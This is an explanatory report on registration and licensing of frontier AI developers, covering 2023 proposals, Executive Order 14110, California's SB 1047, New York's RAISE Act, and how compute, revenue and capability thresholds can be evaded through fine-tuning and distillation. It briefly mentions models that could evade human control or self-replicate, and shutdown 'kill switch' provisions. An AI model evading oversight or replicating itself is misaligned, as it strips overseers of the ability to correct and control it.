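# Licensing and Registration of Frontier AI Developers as a Minimal Nonproliferation Tool

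## What registration and licensing mean, and how the proposals began

Registration and licensing are two ways for a government to control frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Under a registration rule, a developer must declare itself or its model to a government office, which cannot refuse the declaration. Under a licensing rule, the developer needs permission, which the government can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. Legislators, researchers and several AI companies have argued for one or the other since 2023. One aim of these proposals is nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control that here means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors.

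### Frontier models and the few firms that train them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a general-purpose system, able to perform a wide variety of tasks, that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems in existence. An earlier white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), defines it as a highly capable general model that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, or by evading human control. That paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It uses "could" deliberately, because many of the safeguards it recommends apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. It also acknowledges that the definition is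 too loose for a statute.

A developer makes such a model by passing enormous quantities of text, code and other data through a network and repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, which perhaps no model had yet crossed. The final internal numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

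The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create, Anderljung and colleagues estimate, while using a finished one was vastly cheaper. Few organisations can therefore build a frontier model, though far more could misuse one. The number of developers depends on what counts as a frontier model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, counts twenty companies that signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. By the middle of 2026, five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) had agreed to let a federal testing centre examine their models before release.

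Capabilities can spread beyond this small group in several ways. A developer can publish the weights, a thief can take them, or a rival can build something equivalent. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. A month later a Stanford team spent less than $600 training LLaMA further on sample outputs from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Later research suggests that the copy fell short of the original. Building an equivalent from scratch takes longer. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and an outside group needed about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Anderljung and colleagues, who collected these cases, warn that the cases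 are not necessarily typical and that some of the copying was harmless or useful.

The cases show that a government has leverage before the weights leave the developer, when one company holds the capability and officials can contact it. Once the weights are out, officials may have no one to contact. A rule that binds only the original developer also can't stop a rival from building the same capability independently, so the rule has to bind the rival as well.

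### To declare, to ask permission, to pay afterwards

Company registration is a familiar example of a register. Anyone who founds a company enters it in a public record, and the registrar does not judge whether the business is a good idea. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) point out in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that the record exists so that customers and suppliers can tell a real company from a sham. With a driving licence, an examiner can fail the candidate, the licence can carry conditions such as wearing glasses, and a court can take it away. A speeding fine is an example of a third kind of power, punishment after the event, in which the state acts only once the driver has broken a rule. Liability also applies after the event, but the injured person brings the claim.

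Timing matters for nonproliferation because a fine can deter a careless company but cannot recover model weights that thousands of people have already copied. Anderljung and colleagues therefore describe licensing as the "more anticipatory, preventative approach" and compare it with the permissions that governments require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

A government may require a licence before a model's wide release, as drug regulators do when they demand tests before a company sells a medicine, or before training. Approval at the earlier stage is rarer, but it exists where the object itself is dangerous. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone tests them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. Anderljung and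 colleagues also give practical reasons for requiring a licence before training: thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers often use a model internally, or test it on small groups, long before the public sees it. A release licence can stop a company from publishing weights, but only a rule that starts earlier can make the company guard them before release.

Registration and licensing count as minimal tools because they bind developers whom the government can already name, and neither requires officials to trace chips, inspect network traffic or watch the people who use AI. In the same month as the white paper, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) proposed a broader scheme. It recommended that the federal government track the data centres capable of producing frontier models, impose minimum cybersecurity standards on them, and require identity checks on customers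 who use large amounts of compute. That scheme would cover data centre operators and their customers as well as model developers. "Minimal" here refers to the narrow scope of registration and licensing. A licence with many conditions may still be a very heavy burden for the handful of firms that need one.

A drawback of this narrow reach is that Hadfield and colleagues expect "most if not all compliance" to come from people who mean no harm. They still regard registration as useful because it separates scrupulous people from those who avoid registering, so the police can look more closely at the second group. The argument is sound, but it assumes that someone notices who hasn't registered, and a register by itself lists only those who have.

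### The proposals of 2023

Licensing entered American politics on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged Congress to regulate his own industry and proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). The law firm Pillsbury's summary of the hearing lists the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among those who supported a federal agency for AI. There were also calls for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, linked licensing to proliferation. He wanted the government to be able to rule that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world, including to our competitors".

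*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July and was the most careful early statement of the idea. It identifies three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and capabilities spread quickly. In response, it proposes registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, a process for writing safety standards, and ways to make developers comply. Licensing is only one option for securing compliance, alongside voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that can issue fines.

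The paper supports licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It cautions that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It also warns that early rules might become fixed while the technology is still poorly understood, that regulators without expertise might end up serving the companies they oversee, and that regulation can strengthen the leading firms. The last concern deserves attention because the paper's authors include employees of those firms. The proposed remedies, including subsidies for smaller developers and waiting periods before officials may take jobs in the industry, only partly address it. Public opinion was less cautious. The paper cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that approves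 certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey found 70 percent support.

Gillian Hadfield, one of the 24 authors and an adviser to OpenAI since 2018, published a smaller proposal the same month with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Their complaint was ignorance. Governments knew about large models only what companies chose to disclose, and the companies themselves could merely guess at what their competitors had. Hadfield and colleagues therefore asked for a national registry with these features:

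- It would cover models above a threshold of size and capability, which they placed near and slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.
- Developers would disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, in confidence. They would hand over neither the model nor the data.
- A secure office in an existing department, such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, could run the registry at first, and existing export-control law might allow a start without new legislation.
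- Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask a developer for proof of registration.

They distinguished this from the European Union's draft AI Act, which at that stage would have put details of such models in a public database and added further duties. Their registry required no safety test or approval, but the penalties for deceptive disclosure included removal from the registry. Since nobody could lawfully use an unregistered model, removal would have taken the model off the market. That is close to the power to withdraw a licence, although it would be triggered by dishonesty or inadequate disclosure rather than by a finding that the model was unsafe.

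*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, again including Hadfield, developed the idea at greater length. It described a central database of frontier models to which developers would have to report before public release. A duty tied to release does not cover the earlier period when, by the white paper's reasoning, a model can already be stolen.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, went further. They announced a legislative framework on 8 September 2023, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2023). The framework, archived by AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies to "register with an independent oversight body" if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models,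 such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. This was in fact a licence, because a company would obtain it only by maintaining programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reports. The body could also audit applicants. The senators combined licensing with penalties after the fact, through enforcement by the oversight body and private lawsuits, and with export controls on advanced models and hardware. Including facial recognition took the scheme well beyond frontier models and beyond nonproliferation. AGORA still listed the framework as a proposal in September 2024.

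### A reporting duty, a veto and a reversal

On 30 October 2023, without waiting for Congress, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, the most powerful general models. The companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it, and state who owned and possessed the model weights and how the weights were secured. They also had to report the results of red-team tests on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. In these tests, testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

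Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty, with the threshold set at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though real training runs more slowly.

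This amounted to registration, because the reporting clauses did not let the government refuse a training run or a release. The order went beyond the minimal form in one respect, by also requiring the Secretary to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Schuett and colleagues observed in 2024 that the reporting requirements applied to systems more advanced than any then in existence, so the order's immediate reach was small.

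California tried heavier regulation in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill is more useful as evidence of how much regulation was politically possible at the time than as an example of licensing. According to CSIS, it would have placed obligations on developers, the companies that supply them with compute, and auditors. One of its most controversial provisions concerned a "kill switch", the full shutdown of a model and its copies past certain levels of risk. Industry objected strongly, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He commissioned a report on frontier AI policy instead, and a year later signed a lighter bill by the same senator, which mainly requires developers to disclose their precautions.

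The federal reporting duty lost its basis soon after the veto, when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. In May of that year Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune contrasted with his 2023 proposal for a licensing agency. Trump signed his own order on frontier models in June 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the order made government review before release voluntary, and *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that it expressly ruled out licensing.

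By the end of November 2026, three states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. New York had also opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A federal licence was still only a proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Representative Jayapal had not yet introduced her plan as a bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only through a federal judge.

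## Who is covered by thresholds of compute, money and capability

A registration or licensing requirement needs a test to determine which developers it covers. In New York, companies first apply that test to themselves. In November 2026, the National Law Review advised developers to write a "coverage memorandum" recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to the state. Other laws and proposals use similar criteria: how much compute went into a model, how much money its developer earns or spends, and what the model can do.

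### Estimating the compute of a training run

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it chooses before it begins:

$$C = 6ND$$

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers whose final values are the model weights), and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) on which the model trains. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula ignores some smaller calculations, and for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

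A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

$$C = 6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A developer training a model with 400 billion parameters would cross the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 4.2 trillion tokens, and the threshold of 10^26 FLOP that New York and California use at about 42 trillion. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is close to this size and falls between the two thresholds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from its parameter count and the size of its dataset.

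Compute thresholds appeal to regulators in large part because compute can be calculated before a model is finished, so the duty can begin early. The European Commission's *Article 52* page says that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* likewise covers anyone who has started to train a model and "intends to use" enough compute.

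Compute is also expensive, so a high compute threshold covers few developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms build one.

A training run of this size is also hard to hide. The smallest cluster that had to be reported under President Biden's 2023 order would contain about 100,000 chips, assuming each performed 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip that year. Outsiders can often tell who has that much hardware. When Epoch searched for large models, it started with seven companies it knew had enough: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance.

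Outsiders find it much harder to measure the compute used in a particular training run. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial developers do not publish this figure. Where a developer gives too few details, Epoch infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. On models of known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch used this method to estimate 6.4 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so an average error could mean that the true figure is above the 10^26 threshold. To determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it, officials therefore depend on the developer's own figure or on a right to inspect its records.

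Even the developer's own figure can be ambiguous. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would have to settle:

- Many developers now train models partly on text that other models have written. Does the compute for producing that text count?
- Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved copy. Does the developer count the lost work?
- If a model keeps learning after its release, does all the compute for running it become training compute?

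They add that states could answer such questions differently, so that the law would cover a model in one state but not in another. They also say that companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

### Two compute lines and the models above them

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, but the provider can submit arguments against that classification with its notification. New York's RAISE Act has no such provision and classifies any general-purpose model above 10^26 operations as a frontier model, even if it is harmless. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and other material changes that the developer makes later. The Act exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act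 For Frontier AI Models* describes the Act's compute and revenue thresholds as the same as California's.

Neither number marks a known point of danger. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls 10^26 arbitrary, and Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research finding that models above it are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of California's vetoed bill, which used the same number, defended the number as a rough way to include the generation of models after GPT-4. That seems a fair defence of a first filter, since models trained with more compute have generally done better on tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats compute as an initial filter, and describes the trade-offs in setting the threshold. A threshold above the frontier applies only to models whose abilities are hard to predict, one at the frontier may come too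 late for some dangerous models, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden developers needlessly.

That paper, from March 2025, placed 10^26 above the frontier, but Epoch estimates that Grok-3, which xAI had released a month earlier, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. The researcher Sara Hooker warned in 2024 that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. *Training Compute Thresholds* accepts some of her points but replies that she misdescribes the regulations that already use them. The counts so far support her warning about obsolescence.

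| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | Epoch's list |
| Start of 2027 | not given | about 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch's projection |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Start of 2030 | not given | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch's projection |

The figures for 2028 come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and are medians with 90 percent confidence intervals. The figures for 2027 and 2030 come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and their ranges run from a low scenario to a high one. The forecasts roughly agree. If Epoch's median grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within the other paper's interval.

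Epoch's list stops in mid-2025 and names 22 other models that might exceed 10^25. One of the two models above 10^26, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, is included based on an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. Epoch's projection counts only notable, publicly known models and treats a base model and its later variants as one, so a law that counted each variant separately would include more models.

The number of covered models grows because the threshold stays fixed while the largest training runs use more compute. In Epoch's median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold set at the frontier would equal only a tenth of the largest run's compute about eighteen months later. The number of notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run would rise far more slowly, to 11 in 2030. Officials could keep the list short by raising the threshold every year,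 but this would release older models from the duty even though they had become no safer.

A register of companies also grows more slowly than a list of models. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, of which seven were American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Only Anthropic and xAI had models with training compute estimated above 10^26 FLOP, although several OpenAI and Google models had no estimate.

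### Revenue and research spending

New York requires only "large frontier developers" to register, meaning those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. According to The Paypers, these include OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller frontier developers do not have to register, but they must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

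The version of the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The later change to revenue made the test easier to apply, because companies already calculate their revenue, but it also weakened the link with dangerous work. A laboratory funded by investors could train a model at several times 10^26 operations and not have to register, because it has sold nothing. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2028, and it may complete a training run in between.

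Ball and Ramakrishnan want to move further from compute. In a paper they wrote before Ball joined the White House science office, they argue that an entity-based threshold should decide who falls under a frontier AI law. Their sample clause defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending removes most of the delay in New York's test.

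Their argument starts from a change in how developers improve models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. A few months later it released o3-mini, which matched the full o1 in mathematics and coding. Epoch thinks all of OpenAI's "mini" models are probably below 10^25 FLOP, so neither the European nor the American compute threshold would cover them. A spending test does cover a large company's small models, because it applies to the company and everything it trains.

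Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that lie outside any single model. An intruder may steal a training method, an employee may sabotage safety systems, or a developer may quietly abolish an internal safeguard. They compare AI developers to banks, which American law already regulates partly as institutions because a failure inside a bank can make a sound product dangerous overnight. Drug law instead applies to individual products, which a firm can rarely make more dangerous after shipping them.

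A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic, for example in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. New York addresses the same problem in a simple way, by including affiliates.

They are less confident about dangerous models from small developers. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a law covering only the largest spenders would miss most of the danger, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the rest. They think the law would be necessary even then, because the leading firms would bring risks of their own. The concession is serious for nonproliferation, which is supposed to keep such capabilities from spreading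 to many people.

Anthropic (2026) combines the two kinds of test in its *Advanced AI Framework*, the basis for the draft bill it later sent to Congress. The framework covers a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute condition excludes rich companies that train no large models, while the money condition excludes small firms that have just crossed 10^25 FLOP. Counting spending as well as revenue brings in well-funded laboratories without customers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules, which would apply to both it and its main competitors.

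Money thresholds also become outdated. A spending threshold will probably need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect, but Epoch finds that investment in the hardware for the largest training run has roughly tripled each year. In July 2025, PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reported that the company had proposed a revenue threshold of about $100 million. Eleven months later, Anthropic's figure was five times as high, although the newer framework also places more requirements on developers. Anthropic now recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

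### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold would seem the natural choice, since legislators worry about capability and use compute and money only as proxies for it. The EU already allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute. In guidance it calls preliminary, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer whose model falls below the compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations therefore cannot be sure that it is outside the systemic-risk rules.

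US federal policy centres on a capability test. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the designation, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to finish the benchmark, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes. The only consequence of designation is the voluntary review.

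In principle, the benchmark can identify a small, cheap model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, which a compute or spending threshold would miss. It can also exclude a very large model that is bad at hacking. It does not measure how much a model helps with biological weapons, so a model dangerous only in that way would fall outside the definition.

Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train a model to the test, but it also leaves the company unsure whether its model qualifies. A developer can estimate training compute itself as 6ND, but under the order it learns whether its model qualifies only by engaging with the government, as Bharath Reddy observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* likewise describes developers seeking the determination by volunteering.

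Timing is a problem for any capability threshold, including a public one. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when testers are least able to assess them. By the time a test gives a clear result, the weights exist and can be stolen. They also note that if the law applies only to developers whose models show dangerous abilities, developers have an incentive to stay outside it by not looking for those abilities. The federal benchmark reduces this second problem for models that reach the state's testers, because the state does the testing. Anthropic does not propose a capability threshold now, but says in its framework that one may make sense as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

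### Four developers under five tests

Four hypothetical developers show how the tests can give different results. The first has $100 million in revenue, a modest research budget and an unremarkable model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The second is an investor-funded laboratory with no revenue, research spending of $2 billion a year and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The third is a large AI company with several models above 10^26 FLOP and a small one, at 5 × 10^24, that is very good at hacking. The fourth is a team with a $5 million budget and a small model similar to the third developer's.

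| Developer | EU compute line | New York registration | Anthropic's framework | $1 billion spending clause | US cyber benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest firm, ordinary model | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Laboratory without revenue | yes | no | yes | yes | depends on its score |
| Large company, small hacking model | company only | company only | yes | yes | yes, if tested |
| Small team, small hacking model | no | no | no | no | yes, if tested |

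Under EU law, a modest firm covered by mistake has to submit a notification and may have to argue its case with the Commission. That mistake is tolerable for a register. Under a licensing system, the same mistake would mean a delay or a refusal, which is a reason to set the threshold for licensing higher than the one for registration.

"Company only" means officials already know the large company because of its bigger models, but its small model falls below the threshold and is exempt from the duties that apply to listed models. Anthropic's framework narrows that gap, because a developer's regular risk reports would cover every model it offers to outside users.

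Only the cyber benchmark could identify the small team's model, but the team would have to submit the model voluntarily, without knowing in advance what score makes a model "covered".

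## What compute thresholds miss when training is split, distilled or fine-tuned

A small team can have a model that is very good at hacking without paying for a large training run. It can build on a model that another company trained, train on the answers of a stronger model, or give a modest model far more time on each problem. In each case, the compute a law attributes to the team understates what its model can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several such techniques and suggests wording that would cover them. It cautions that its figures for the compute saved come from experiments that were not designed to measure those savings.

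### Training in stages and across companies

Developers usually train a language model in at least two stages. Pre-training uses most of the compute and gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning refines those abilities with smaller amounts of specially prepared data. Both stages consist of the same basic operations, so the boundary between them is partly a matter of labels. President Biden's 2023 reporting order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its compute threshold, so the label a developer chose could have affected whether it had to report.

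New York's RAISE Act, which adds the developer's later training to the total, leaves no such doubt. The New York State Senate's text expressly includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a score rewards the better ones. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends another 7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

$$3.6 \times 10^{25} + 7 \times 10^{25} = 1.06 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

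Neither training stage reaches 10^26 operations alone, but the two combined do. The EU's AI Act also counts the stages together, since its threshold refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training.

The answer is less certain when one company trains the base model and an unrelated company does the rest. New York defines a frontier model by the total compute, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. In the example, neither company has used 10^26 FLOP itself. On a strict reading, there would be a frontier model but no frontier developer, so nobody would owe the duties. The text is ambiguous, though, and a court might read it more broadly because the definition of a developer refers back to a count that includes the original run.

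Companies that plan together to split a training run are less able to avoid the threshold. The Act's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the partners probably count as one developer. The same phrase should cover two subsidiaries of one parent, which is useful because the Act expressly adds up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. It would not cover a company that downloads a published model and trains it further without contacting the original developer. In Europe, the provider of a jointly developed model is typically the consortium's coordinator but can be the consortium itself, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

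A legislature could close New York's gap by counting all the compute that anyone has put into a model and its predecessors, and by placing the duty on whichever company did the latest material training. That company would then need to know, or estimate, how much compute earlier developers used.

A cumulative count still misses savings from training a model in stages. In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, adds parameters and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76 percent of the compute. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch could then take between 2.9 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25, which is below New York's threshold even if the developer reported all of it. They recommend that officials correct the count for the saving, but officials would need to know that the developer had used the technique.

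### Fine-tuning an existing model

Most fine-tuning is small, and most is harmless. In the three model families that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, fine-tuning used less than a tenth as much compute as the original training. They think fine-tuning generally adjusts a model's abilities without greatly extending them. A law that treated every company with a customised chatbot as a frontier developer would fill its register with irrelevant entries, so legislators need to set a minimum for fine-tuning.

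The proposals and laws set that minimum in different places:

- Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They chose the figure because fine-tuning raised performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it reached 14.4 percent of the original compute.
- The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most modifications will not meet. Even above it, the company has to document only its own changes and the new training data.
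- California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered a model that someone had made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million.
- New York sets no percentage. Its only qualification is the word "material", and the National Law Review advises companies that fine-tuning needs closer assessment.

These rules can classify the same model differently. Suppose a developer fine-tunes its own 9 × 10^25 FLOP model with another 1.2 × 10^25. New York counts both, so the total is 1.02 × 10^26 and the model crosses the threshold. Under the 15 percent rule, the addition would not count because it is only about 13 percent of the original, and the model would stay below the threshold. New York's wording protects better against a developer that stops just short of a threshold, and it adds little burden here because the developer already knows both numbers.

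According to Freshfields, if an outside company cannot find or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission has it compare the compute it used itself with a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. This is a practical solution that New York could copy. The one-third rule has an odd effect, though, because the more compute the original developer used, the more an outsider can add before becoming responsible for the result.

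All of these minimums miss gains in narrow skills. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning can significantly affect performance on particular tasks. One of their examples is Minerva, a model that Google improved by fine-tuning on mathematics. One ability may improve greatly while a general score barely changes. This is the more worrying case for nonproliferation, because a government trying to contain help with biological weapons cares about that ability rather than the average.

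California's bill partly addressed this with its category of "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and copies combined with other software. These later versions were covered however little new compute went into them. But the category applied only if the parent model was covered, so derivatives of a model below the threshold were left out, even if they became dangerous.

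### Distillation and the missing teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can acquire abilities that took the teacher's developer a lot of compute to produce. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

The law counts the student's training. In Europe it also counts the compute for generating synthetic training data, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports, which answers one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about ambiguous compute. The addition is usually tiny, however. Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese companies together obtained 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, that would make 16 billion tokens. Generating them with a teacher of 400 billion parameters takes about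 two operations per parameter per token, and training a student of the same size on them once takes six:

$$(2 + 6) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 5.1 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is about 0.14 percent of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the base model in the earlier example. The token and parameter figures are assumptions, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. Most of the compute went into the teacher's original training, which the student's total leaves out.

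Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold saving in compute when a developer reuses an existing model. A student model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of its own training could then count as 2 × 10^26, well above New York's threshold. Tenfold is an upper estimate, so applying it to every distilled model would overstate the abilities of many.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the earlier text of the RAISE Act, had a simpler clause. It classified a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The later text replaced that article, and its definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause.

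Losing the distillation clause matters less than it seems, because the old duties fell only on developers that met the Act's original $100 million spending test. A company whose only model was distilled for $6 million would have had no duties. The clause mainly covered small models from companies that already met the test. It also defined distillation as training a *smaller* model with similar abilities, which would have left room for dispute over a student model as large as its teacher. Better wording would drop the size comparison and make the student's developer responsible regardless of its earlier spending.

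### The accusations against Chinese developers

A distillation clause also needs proof of where the training data came from, and the public dispute over Chinese models suggests how hard that proof is to get. In 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and successful reasoning model. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accusation and a larger one from February 2026, in which Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain the 16 million exchanges. Anthropic warned that the resulting models would lack safeguards and could help people develop weapons or commit cybercrime.

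OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House of Representatives committee that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports both complaints alongside the accusation that American developers had themselves trained on other people's data without permission. That accusation concerns fairness and doesn't settle whether the copying happened.

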